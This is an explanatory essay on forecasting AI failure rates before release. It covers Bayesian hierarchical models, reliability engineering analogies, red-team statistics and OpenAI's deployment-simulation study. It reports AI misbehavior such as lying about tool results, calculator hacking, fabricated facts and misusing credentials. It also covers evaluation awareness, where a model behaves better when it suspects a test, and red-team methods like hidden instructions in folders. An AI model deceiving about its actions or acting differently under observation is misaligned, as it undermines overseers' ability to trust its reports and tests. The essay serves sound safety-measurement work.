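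Estimates based on predecessors are still rough. Some failure categories are so rare that chance accounts for part of the change in their rates. A rate of 5 per 100,000 means only 10 failures in a sample of 200,000 conversations. Rates also move while a model is in service. For the median category, Williams and colleagues found more variation within a single deployment than between neighboring ones, though updates to the system prompt, the standing instructions that OpenAI gives the model, may explain some of the variation within a deployment. Above the 75th percentile, the differences between deployments were larger.

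Evidence from one company's chat models may not carry over to another developer, or to a generation with a new architecture. In those cases the forecaster has to judge by what factor the new generation's failure rate could plausibly differ from the usual rate. A forecaster who would be surprised by a difference of more than a factor of 7 is assuming a τ of about 1.

Röver and colleagues note that overestimating τ is often less harmful than underestimating it, because it moves the analysis toward treating each group separately. They add that 95% ranges based on an informative prior contain the true value 95% of the time only on average over that prior. If a developer's generations vary much more than the prior suggests, the forecasts will miss more often. A forecaster who can't defend any single prior could use worst-case priors.

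### Predecessor analysis and heritage data

Engineers have long forecast new products from old ones with less statistics. PTC's *Predecessor Analysis Overview*, part of the documentation for a reliability-software product, gives the standard formula:

new failure rate = predecessor's field rate × new product's predicted rate ÷ predecessor's predicted rate.

PTC justifies the method by arguing that a new product is likely to be "more evolutionary than revolutionary". The predicted rates come from an engineering model that accounts for complexity, stress and operating environment. Both rates may be wrong by a large factor, but the error cancels if the factor is the same for both products.

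For AI, a developer could replace the predicted rates with results from running the same test on both generations. In OpenAI's replay of coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received 34 serious flags and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, so the formula would forecast Astra's failure rate in service as 0.47 times Sol's. On the log scale, this is a drift model whose step comes from testing the new generation instead of from history. It avoids guessing at trends, but it assumes that tests overstate or understate real failure rates by the same factor in both generations. A model that recognizes tests more often than its predecessor would break that assumption.

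The formula also gives a single number with no range. Random variation in the failure counts alone makes the ratio of 0.47 uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and any change in how test results relate to failures in use adds to that uncertainty. If the new model has no failures in the test, the formula forecasts a failure rate of zero.

*Use of heritage data and other partially applicable information in reliability prediction* (Droguett and Mosleh, 2008) offers a Bayesian method for predicting the reliability of systems still under development. The method combines warranty data, test data and engineers' judgments of how design changes will affect reliability. The warranty and test data may come from earlier revisions of the system or from similar products. Droguett and Mosleh validated the method against failures observed in a diagnostic medical system and applied it to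 an example from the car industry.

Judgments about design changes need some skepticism. *A Design Heritage-Based Forecasting Methodology for Risk Informed Management of Advanced Systems* explains that a new design on paper always looks more reliable than the one in service, because it addresses all the known failures of the older design and its own have not yet had a chance to appear. The paper proposes increasing uncertainty with the distance between the new design and existing ones. In a hierarchical model, that means using a larger τ for a generation with a new architecture than for one that only received more training.

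### Two-stage Bayes in nuclear reliability

Nuclear engineers have used hierarchical models of failure rates since the 1980s. A pump at one plant may have run for years without failing, so analysts use data on similar pumps elsewhere. Kaplan (1983), in *On a Two-Stage Bayesian Procedure for Determining Failure Rates from Experiential Data*, applied Bayes' theorem twice, first to derive a general distribution of failure rates and then to adapt it to the specific machine. Like the model above, Kaplan's combined Poisson counts with a lognormal distribution of rates.

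*Two-stage Bayesian models* (Bunea, Charitos and colleagues, 2003) reviews the method for ZEDB, a German database of nuclear plant failures. The analyst must supply a *hyperprior*, a prior on the parameters that describe how plants differ, such as μ and τ. As plants keep running, each one's failure rate becomes better known, but the number of plants stays the same. The paper concludes that with only about ten plants, the data never outweigh the hyperprior. The hyperprior matters even more for an AI developer with only three or four generations.

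The choices can matter a lot, as in their smallest data set, which covers three plants with one failure among them in 17,000 hours. A lognormal distribution of rates gave a median of 0.7 failures per 10,000 hours for the plant of interest, and a gamma distribution gave 2.1. Within the lognormal model, four versions of one rule for choosing a neutral hyperprior gave upper 95% points between 0.8 and 2.5.

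Another weakness of the gamma model is that its likelihood has no peak, so the analyst has to cut off the range of possible parameters somewhere. Earlier work had found that reasonable cut-offs could change results by a factor of 5. The lognormal likelihood did have a peak in the data examined, and the cut-off hardly mattered there. Software can also make the dangerous error of underestimating the spread. Vaurio and Jänkälä report in *Evaluation and Comparison of Estimation Methods for Failure Rates and Probabilities* that, in the limit, some two-stage calculations behave as if all plants were identical, which is equivalent to setting τ to zero.

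In *Performance of Empirical Bayes Estimation Techniques Used in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Gribok, Agarwal and Yadav (2018) used records from American reactors to test whether borrowing helps. They estimated failure rates for five types of component from 1998–2000 data, then compared the estimates with each plant's rate in 2001–2015. They used *empirical Bayes* methods, which estimate the common distribution from the data instead of giving it a hyperprior. The best of these methods had smaller errors than estimates from each plant's own early record, sometimes about half as large.

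That was an average over plants. Across all five components, the best method was less accurate than the plant's own record in 75 of 218 cases. The loss of accuracy could be particularly large for plants with unusually high failure rates, because shrinkage pulled their estimates down toward those of the other plants. Nobody can tell beforehand which estimates shrinkage will make worse.

Of the methods tested, the industry-wide average is the closest to a forecast for a generation with no record, because it makes no adjustment for the individual plant. It was among the three most accurate methods, even though a statistical test had rejected the hypothesis that all plants shared one failure rate. But it too would have the largest errors for the plants that failed most, and a new AI model has no early record to show whether it is similarly prone to failure.

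## What capability evaluations and red-team findings add

Incident records from earlier generations can't show whether a new AI model is unusually prone to failure, but tests of the model itself may. How well a test result predicts failures in use depends on what the test measures.

### Three kinds of tests

A *capability evaluation* measures what a model can do, such as the share of programming problems it solves. A *propensity evaluation* measures what it tends to do when nobody is trying to make it misbehave, such as how often it claims to have run a check that it skipped. In *red-teaming*, testers deliberately try to make the model fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that red teams, unlike fixed benchmarks, can adapt their attacks to the system they are testing.

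| Test | Question | What the result implies for failures in use |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | Can the model do it? | A model that can't do something can't cause failures that require it |
| Propensity evaluation | How often does it do it unprompted? | A failure rate for conditions like those in the test |
| Red-teaming | Can a motivated tester make it happen? | The failure is possible, at a rate that depends on what users try |

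Suppose the failure is deleting files without permission. A capability evaluation shows that the model can delete files. In a propensity evaluation, it deletes the wrong ones in 1 of every 5,000 ordinary cleanup tasks. If cleanup makes up 2% of real use, these errors alone would cause 4 failures per million tasks of all kinds. A red team then hides misleading instructions in a folder and gets the model to delete files in 30 of 100 attempts. That result adds to the forecast only if real users' folders contain such instructions.

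A low capability score is reassuring only if the testers got the model's best performance. They may have given it too few tools or attempts, or the model may have detected the test and performed below its ability.

### Test scores as predictors

In the hierarchical model, each generation's log failure rate varied around a common mean μ. A test score can replace that mean with a line:

log λ = *a* + *b* × score + *u*.

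Here *a* sets the overall level, *b* is the change in the log failure rate for each extra point of the score, and *u* is the generation effect, the part of the difference that the score doesn't explain. The generation effect has mean zero and standard deviation τ, so a useful test makes τ smaller.

Suppose the invented developer's three generations, with 20, 6 and 3 failures per million conversations, scored 60, 70 and 80 on a test of following instructions. The best-fitting *b* is −0.095, so each extra point is associated with a failure rate about 9% lower. The fitted line explains 98% of the variance in the log rates, and its forecast for a fourth generation that scores 85 is 1.7 failures per million conversations.

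This close fit is weak evidence because three points minus two fitted parameters leave only one degree of freedom. A 95% range therefore needs a multiplier of 12.7 instead of 1.96. The range for *b* runs from −0.28 to +0.09, so higher scores might go with more failures. The forecast is uncertain by a factor of 64 in either direction. A fourth generation of data would reduce the multiplier to 4.3, which is still large.

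The developer may also have picked the test because it fit. A test whose scores were unrelated to failures would have about a 10% chance of fitting three generations this well, so a developer with 40 such tests could expect about four to fit by chance. Because the scores rose by ten points each generation, the generation number would fit equally well, so the data can't separate the effect of what the test measures from the effects of everything else that changed between generations.

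So *b* needs an informative prior, just as τ did. Predecessor analysis, the engineering formula that multiplies the old field rate by a ratio of predicted rates, is the special case where the score is the log of the test failure rate and *b* is fixed at 1. Setting *b* to 0 would ignore the test. With *b* at 1, the forecast failure rate for GPT-6 Astra was 0.47 times that of GPT-5.6 Sol. With *b* at 0.5, it would be about 0.7 times. If the prior is centered on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, uncertainty about *b* alone makes the forecast uncertain by a factor of 2.1 in each direction.

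As with τ, a developer that tests for dozens of failure types could learn more about *b* by comparing the change in test rate with the change in field rate for each type.

### Why a more capable model can fail more often

Even the sign of *b* can differ between failure types. Greater capability usually reduces simple mistakes, such as faulty arithmetic, but it can increase failures that require skill, such as getting around an access restriction, which a weak model may try to do without succeeding.

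Suppose one generation tries to use a forbidden password in 1 of 10,000 tasks and succeeds 20% of the time. Its successor tries half as often but succeeds 80% of the time. Successful misuse rises from 2 to 4 per 100,000 tasks, although the model's propensity has improved. People also give more capable models harder jobs and more access, which changes the exposure. Each type of failure needs its own *b*, because a single one would average over these opposing effects. Risk models that link benchmark scores to particular harms also describe the steps between the ability and the harm. They matter most for abilities that no earlier generation had.

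### How precisely a test measures its score

The score in the equation is also an estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates two quantities that evaluators often confuse: *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the exact questions in a test, and *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. A forecaster needs generalized accuracy, which is less certain because a different sample of questions would have given a different score. NIST, the US standards agency that published the paper, reports in its summary, *New Report*, that some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

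The UK AI Security Institute's HiBayES software applies hierarchical models to this problem. Test answers are nested, with repeated answers grouped by question, questions by subject, and subjects by broad domain (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, *HiBayES*, 2025). The software estimates all levels together and uses results from each group to inform estimates for the others, which helps when a group has fewer than 20 answers. It treats a test score much as the previous section's model treats a failure rate, with domains in place of generations.

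In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, with an estimated accuracy of 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. A plain average over all questions is about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. HiBayES puts overall accuracy midway between the two domains. Neither overall figure is a forecast of errors in use, which depend on the user's mix of tasks. If nine in ten tasks are coding and the rest are reasoning, the expected accuracy is 51%.

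The example also shows how a prior on spread can be too tight. Luettgau and colleagues measure accuracy on the *logit* scale, the log of the odds of a correct answer, and give the spread between domains a half-normal prior with scale 0.1. The two domains differ by 1.8 on that scale. Each domain has over a thousand answers, so the prior hardly affects the estimates for these two, but it would make a forecast for an untested third domain far too confident.

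A follow-up, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compares four ways of calculating uncertainty. On a test of AI agents, the hierarchical model's estimates of the benefit of extra reasoning were a quarter as sensitive to the amount of data as those from a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results.

Priors can also decide a comparison. In *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2024), Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton simulate two models on three tasks. Model B gets 115 of 200 questions right on the first task and model A gets 100. They tie on the other two, which have 10,000 and 20,000 questions. Resampling the answers leaves it unclear which model is better, while a hierarchical model correctly favors B. But its priors carried as much weight as about 4,000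 imaginary questions per task and already put B's accuracy at 52.5% and A's at 50%. Most of B's estimated advantage on the two tied tasks therefore comes from the prior. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), another Bayesian framework for testing language models, supports reusing earlier evidence this way only "when justified".

A test provides even less information when its prompts are similar. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) grouped attack prompts by meaning and found that the usual methods overstate the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. At the upper end, 520 prompts provide only as much information as about 93 independent ones. If the model fails on none of them, the rule of three then gives an upper bound of 3.2% on the failure rate, instead of 0.6%.

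None of this accounts for what people use the model for. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) criticize HiBayES for this omission and add an *operational profile*, the share of each kind of task in real use. They weight each domain's failure rate by that domain's share of use, as in the coding example above. They also replace the single prior with a set of plausible priors and report the resulting range of estimates. Their method assumes that each task starts in a fresh session, so it doesn't suit agents whose earlier actions affect later ones.

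### Predicting scores from earlier models

Evaluators can predict some of a new model's scores without running the tests. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Scores were available for 23% of the model-benchmark pairs. Two numbers per model captured most of the pattern in these scores. One tracks general capability, and the other separates coding and long documents from competition mathematics and web search.

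Zeng and Papailiopoulos's predictor, BenchPress, converts percentage scores to the logit scale. It adds an offset for the model, an offset for the benchmark and a correction built from two factors, then converts the result back to a percentage. When they hid half of each model's scores, the median error was 4.6 percentage points.

A harder test used 27 newly released models. For each one, BenchPress learned only from models released before it and a few of the new model's scores, chosen at random.

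| Known scores of the new model | Median error, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.20 |
| 5 | 4.83 |
| 10 | 2.57 |

The improvement is smaller than it looks, because the calculation counts the known scores as predictions with zero error. If BenchPress is given ten of a model's 30 published scores, a third of the errors would be zero, and the median error over all 30 would be only the 25th percentile of the errors on the 20 scores it had to predict.

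A forecaster who predicts a benchmark score must also turn it into a rate of failures in use, with a *b* that three or four generations are too few to determine. Missing the score by five points matters little around 60% accuracy, where it changes the error rate from 40% to 45%, but near the top of the scale it can change the error rate from 2% to 7%. General capability may be a poor guide to safety in particular, since a safety benchmark and one that checks whether answers stick to a source document were among the five benchmarks least related to it.

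Developers replace benchmarks as models master them, so earlier generations often lack scores on the newest tests. A forecaster could still use BenchPress to predict the missing scores, provided they treat the predictions as uncertain.

### Red-team findings as a biased sample

A red-team finding proves that a failure can happen. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that finding an input that causes a failure doesn't establish how often the failure happens. Red teams often report an *attack success rate*, which looks like a failure rate but depends on how hard the testers tried.

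Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that a reported attack success rate is usually the share of goals that testers achieved, not the share of attempts that worked. One published study reported a success rate of 89% for a method with 392 tries per goal and 31% for a method with a single final try. An attack that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2, up to 50 times each, at a setting that made its replies very random. They got at least one harmful answer for 83% of the requests.

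Suppose testers try each goal 50 times and achieve 40% of their goals. If all the goals are equally hard, each try has a 1.0% chance of success. If 40% of the goals always work and the rest never do, the average chance per try is 40%. The attack success rate, measured as the share of goals achieved, is the same in both cases, so testers need to log every attempt, including failed ones, to tell the cases apart.

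Grading errors also distort measured failure rates. Suppose an automated grader catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If a model gives harmful replies to 0.1% of prompts, the grader would flag 1.1% of its replies. A developer that knows both of the grader's rates can correct for this by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the measured rate and dividing by the difference between 90% and 1%. The grader's rates may differ between models, so the developer has to measure them for each one.

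The developer can turn red-team results into a forecast by reweighting them to match real use. In this hypothetical example, it sorts 1,000 logged red-team attempts by type and estimates from usage logs how common each type is.

| Type of prompt | Red-team attempts | Failures | Failure rate | Share of real conversations | Failures per million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 200 | 0 | 0% | 99.9% | 0 |
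| Rewording or role-play | 500 | 25 | 5% | 0.09% | 45 |
| Expert attack | 300 | 90 | 30% | 0.01% | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 115 | 11.5% | 100% | 75 |

The raw rate of 11.5% is about 1,500 times the reweighted rate of 75 per million. Most of the uncertainty in the reweighted rate comes from plain requests. It assumes they never fail, but the red team tried only 200, none of which failed. By the rule of three, plain requests could still fail up to 1.5% of the time, which would add about 15,000 failures per million conversations. The developer would need 40,000 plain requests without a failure to bring that bound down to 75 per million.

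The shares are uncertain too. If someone publishes the expert attack and its share rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, the forecast rises to 345 per million. A classifier that mistook 0.1% of plain requests for attacks would double the apparent share of attacks. Reweighting also assumes that real users' prompts of each type work as often as the red team's, but most users are less skilled.

A test sets no limit on failures in use without an assumption about how test prompts relate to real ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which all failures come from prompts that are very rare in the test but make up almost all real use. Kaur also compared two well-known sets of attack prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the attack prompts averaged 0.18 in similarity to one another but only about 0.06 to the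 real queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the attack prompts might still resemble what real attackers write.

A red team that finds nothing provides much evidence of safety only if it would probably have succeeded against an unsafe model and failed against a safe one. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, and the developer starts with a 50% probability that its model is unsafe. An unsuccessful campaign lowers that probability to 10%. If the campaign also succeeds against 85% of safe models, the probability falls only to 40%. Kaur recommends measuring the success rate against unsafe models by testing a model known to have the dangerous ability. The whole campaign counts as one trial, even if it contains a hundred attempts, because the testers base each attempt on the previous ones.

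### What the rate of new discoveries shows

Red-teaming can also provide evidence about failures that nobody has found. Suppose a team tests for 400 hours and finds 30 kinds of failure, 12 of them only once. That many one-time findings suggest that there are other kinds the team hasn't found. If most kinds had turned up many times, the team would probably have found nearly everything its methods could find.

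If failures of kind *i* occur at random, *rᵢ* times per hour on average, the chance that the team hasn't seen that kind after *T* hours is *e*^(−*rᵢT*). The expected rate of new discoveries is therefore the sum of *rᵢe*^(−*rᵢT*) over all kinds. The expected number of kinds seen exactly once is the sum of *rᵢTe*^(−*rᵢT*), which is *T* times as large. So the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the hours of testing, estimates the current discovery rate. In the example this is 12/400, or one new kind every 33 hours, compared with an average of one every 13 hours so far.

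This is a version of the *Good–Turing estimator*. *STADS* (2018) applies it to software testing by treating program behaviors as species to be discovered. The method is useful even if no test has exposed an error. An undiscovered error would be a new kind of behavior, so the chance that the next test exposes one can't exceed the chance that it shows any new behavior. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes how to extend the estimate to more future tests.

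*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) calculates an upper bound on the probability that a session shows a kind of failure not seen before. The bound is "anytime-valid", so testers can check it after every session and stop whenever they like. The bound depends on what counts as a new kind of failure. One version of the method uses a language model to group failures that the same fix would address.

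We can't tell from the discovery rate how many kinds of failure remain undiscovered or how serious they are. One new discovery every 33 hours could come from 3 kinds that each appear once in 100 hours or from 300 that each appear once in 10,000. The rate also applies to hours of red-teaming rather than ordinary use, so a forecast for users needs reweighting here too.

Red teams rarely search at random. Testers who find a weakness may explore it for days, which produces many repeats and makes the search look more complete than it is. If they log each kind of failure only once, every failure looks like a one-time finding. *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that results depend on who is on the team, how many rounds of attacks they make and what tools the model can use. A falling discovery rate may therefore mean only that the team has run out of ideas. The developer can check by bringing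 in testers with different skills and counting how many of their first findings are new.

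## Replaying past conversations with an unreleased model

A developer whose previous model is already in service can test the new model on what users wrote, which avoids the need to reweight red-team results. In *deployment simulation*, the developer takes past conversations, removes the old model's last reply from each and has the unreleased model write a new one. The share of new replies that contain a failure is the forecast. OpenAI announced the main test of the method, by Williams and colleagues, in June 2026.

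### The five steps

1. Researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the previous model. They keep each conversation up to that message and drop the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, freeze the instructions for the automated grader of each kind, and count the replies it flags. The developer can use these rates in deciding whether to release the model.
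5. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model.

The last step scores the forecast on whether the list missed an important kind of failure, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the predicted rate came to the real one.

The graders have to stay the same before and after release so that the forecast and the measured rate are comparable, but this can hide the graders' own errors. If a grader misses 80% of some kind of failure both times, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly even though both are a fifth of the true rate.

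### The test on four ChatGPT models

Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 were with GPT-5.4. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team left out enterprise accounts, coding agents, outside software that calls the models directly, and conversations with attached files, so the rates mainly describe ordinary consumer chat.

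A grader built on GPT-5 checked the replies for 20 kinds of behavior. Eleven involved disallowed content, such as hate speech or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of deception or corner-cutting, such as inventing a tool's results.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. It then improved the simulation, registered new forecasts on April 20 and first looked at the outcomes on April 21. The team therefore made the final forecasts without having seen the outcomes, though not entirely before release.

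The team compared the simulation with two simpler methods. The first, the *previous-rate baseline*, is the same-system policy, which carries the old rates over unchanged. The second used Challenging Prompts, a standard OpenAI test built from real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. To turn these test scores into rates, the team fitted a line on log scales for each category, with only three earlier models to determine its two parameters. The test covered nine of the 20 categories.

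### Predicting which rates would rise

The simulation was good at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall, especially when the change was large.

| Changes in failure rates | Simulation correct | Challenging Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nine shared categories, changes of at least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| The same without extremism | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Nine shared categories, all changes | 20 of 27 (74%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |
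| All 20 categories, changes of at least 1.5-fold | 84% | Not available |

Extremism accounts for half of the Challenging Prompts test's six misses in the first row. None of the four models failed any of the test's extremism prompts, so it predicted no change three times, and each prediction counted as a miss. Without extremism, the simulation's lead shrinks to two cases out of ten.

The simulation made one large error in the first row, on sexual content in GPT-5.2. It predicted the rate would fall from 56 to 38 per 100,000 replies, but the real rate rose from 53 to 89.

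Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on the log scale across 60 pairs of category and model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. These figures are less impressive than they look because some failures are over a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that gets this ordering roughly right will correlate well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates, with a median error of about a factor of 1.5 for both.

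### Comparison with the previous rates

The team's main registered hypothesis was that the simulation would beat the previous-rate baseline. If *K* of *N* sampled replies contain a failure and the forecast rate is *p*, the score is

−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)]/*N*.

Lower scores are better, and forecasting the true rate gives the lowest score on average. For a rare failure with true rate *θ*, forecasting *p* instead raises the average score by about *θ* ln(*θ*/*p*) − *θ* + *p*. Forecasting half the true rate therefore adds about 0.19*θ*. The same proportional error adds a hundred times as much for a failure that occurs 300 times per 100,000 replies as for one that occurs 3 times.

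The simulation did better in just over half the categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The table shows some of the largest successes and failures, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Category | GPT-5.2's rate | Simulated forecast | GPT-5.4's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
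| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The team tested how often chance alone would favor the simulation by at least this much. If neither method were better, each category's difference in score could just as easily have had the opposite sign. The team tried all 2²⁰ combinations of signs, about a million, and 66% favored the simulation at least as much as the real result did (*p* = 0.66). The data therefore did not support the hypothesis.

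This result depended largely on a few common failures. Excluding the fabricated-facts category, the simulation would have had the better average. The team had also first entered GPT-5.2's rate for that category as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the baseline look worse. With the error, the simulation was ahead on average (*p* = 0.20), but correcting it put the simulation behind.

The simulation did better against Challenging Prompts, with a lower score in six of nine categories (*p* = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't treat this as confirmation, because they had corrected a mistake in the Challenging Prompts forecasts after seeing the outcomes. A hard test can also produce a forecast that is far too low. GPT-5.4 passed every prompt about non-violent wrongdoing, so the fitted line forecast only 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies, while the actual rate was 11.4.

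Developers can't easily use the simulation's advantage in categories whose rates really changed, because before release they can see only where the simulation predicts a large change. For GPT-5.4, the simulated rate differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by at least 1.5-fold in eight categories. The simulated rate was closer to GPT-5.4's real rate in four of them, and GPT-5.2's rate was closer in the other four.

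Calculator hacking also has a large effect on how wide a forecast's range should be. In the drift model without a trend, the typical error of the previous rates gave an ω of 0.76 on the log scale. The same calculation gives 0.87 for the simulated forecasts. Without calculator hacking, ω is 0.73 for the previous rates and 0.56 for the simulated forecasts. So the simulation would justify a narrower range only if the developer could rule out another error like the one for calculator hacking.

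### Sources of error

A simulated forecast can be wrong because the test environment differs from the real product or because users' conversations have changed. After GPT-5.4's release, the team separated the two causes by having the model also replay its own users' conversations:

forecast ÷ actual rate = (replay of old conversations ÷ replay of new conversations) × (replay of new conversations ÷ actual rate).

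The first ratio compares the same model in the same environment on different conversations, so it measures the effect of changed traffic. The second compares replayed replies with real ones on the same kind of traffic, so it measures the effect of the environment. If the environment halves a rate and the old conversations double it, the two effects cancel and the forecast is right by luck.

The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, was 21 times as common as forecast. The team suspects that the environment errors arose mostly because the simulation generated replies with different software than the real product uses, a problem the team has since addressed.

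A developer can estimate the environment's error before release by running the old model on its own past conversations. For harassment, this gave a simulated rate of 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2, compared with a real rate of 56.0. The simulated rate for GPT-5.4 was 36.5, compared with a real rate of 63.4. Because the two simulated rates were almost equal, the better forecast was that harassment would hardly change.

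OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) now compares models this way, using one simulation for each. Multiplying the old model's real rate by the ratio of the new model's simulated rate to the old model's gives the predecessor-analysis formula, with simulations in place of engineering predictions. For GPT-5.4's nine shared categories, that formula would typically have been off by a factor of 1.4, compared with 1.5 for the raw simulation and 1.6 for the old rates. The improvement is small, and the method can't correct an environment error that affects only the new model.

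Changes in traffic may become more important once the environment improves. The GPT-5.2 conversations ended on January 31, but the team measured GPT-5.4's rates from March 12 to 26, at least 40 days later. Rates vary even while a single model is in service, so this gap may have made the forecasts worse. Williams and colleagues sampled over a long period to cover more kinds of conversation and smooth out seasonal effects, but they now suspect that the most recent conversations would have given better forecasts.

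Week-to-week variation in rates also affects the check after release, because a researcher who chooses the measurement period afterwards can make a forecast look better or worse. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed the period in advance, from 7 to 21 days after release.

### Simulated tools for coding agents

The environment is hardest to reproduce for agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and other systems. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

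OpenAI instead has a second language model write the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to its coding agent, Codex. They provided the tool simulator with four aids:

- the original run, so that identical tool calls could get identical results;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands;
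- a database of past tool calls and responses;
- read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, they showed another model the real and simulated endings of the same task and asked which was real. This judge picked the simulated ending as real 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks in this environment, its rates of misbehavior were also close to those in real use.

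A result near 50% shows only that this judge couldn't tell the endings apart. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the simulated version won 47.5% of comparisons. The figure was 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra, both with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge. The simulations may have become less realistic, or the newer judge may be better at spotting them.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make a forecast too low. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways.

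| Measure | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model classifies the conversation as a test | 5.4% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning states that it is undergoing an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8%, in alignment tests |
| The model's reasoning mentions how people or graders oversee it | 0.12% | 0.84–76% |

Simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real ones on all three measures. OpenAI reports a rate of 5.1% on the first measure. The detector recognized traditional tests mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py. Its false alarms in real conversations largely came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

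The simulated runs matched the original ones less closely for Astra's coding tasks. OpenAI found signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of Astra's simulated runs, 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and 0.76% of the original runs. Astra may have behaved well in more runs because it suspected a test, which could bias a comparison of the two models. OpenAI therefore repeated the comparison using only the tasks where neither model's reasoning showed signs of awareness. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks. This suggests that stated awareness doesn't explain the improvement, although a model might recognize a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

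The original runs came from several models, so their low rate isn't directly comparable with Astra's. OpenAI considers the realism judge's 42.6% more informative. Some causes of awareness also occur in real use. In a forum discussion of the study by Williams and colleagues, one commenter named tool errors and unexpectedly edited files as triggers in both real and simulated conversations.

### Forecasts in later system cards

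OpenAI began publishing simulated rates before the study came out. In its April 2026 card for GPT-5.5, the company called the method experimental and acknowledged "significant biases" in some estimates. By July, when GPT-5.6 came out, OpenAI had changed the simulation too much to fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts against real use.

Such changes can have a large effect. For harassment, the forecast in the April card was about 56 violations per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.5. The forecast in the July card was 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that card's simulations of both models showed no significant difference in harassment. Most of the sixfold gap therefore probably came from changes in measurement. A developer that wants to score its forecasts has to keep the old graders and software running until it has the results, even if it has better ones.

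In the July card, OpenAI predicted only two statistically significant changes in disallowed content. Sexual content would rise by 40%, to 0.07% of replies, and poor responses on mental health would fall by about 40%, to 0.02%. OpenAI used a 10% significance level without correcting for the number of comparisons. With 11 categories, as in the earlier study, chance alone would produce about one significant result on average.

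When GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, the simulated rates differed from the real ones by a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior. These errors don't include the effect of changes in traffic, so the full forecasts are probably less accurate.

The July card includes one rough check for coding agents. The simulation predicted that Sol would take seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' real use of Sol. But some of the replayed tasks came from an early version of Sol, so the traffic was more like Sol's own than it would be for a wholly unreleased model.

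In September, OpenAI used deployment simulation in its safety and alignment evaluations of Astra only for internal coding work. The parts of Astra's system card that cover these evaluations contain no simulated forecast for ChatGPT and no check of July's forecasts for Sol.

### A version for outsiders

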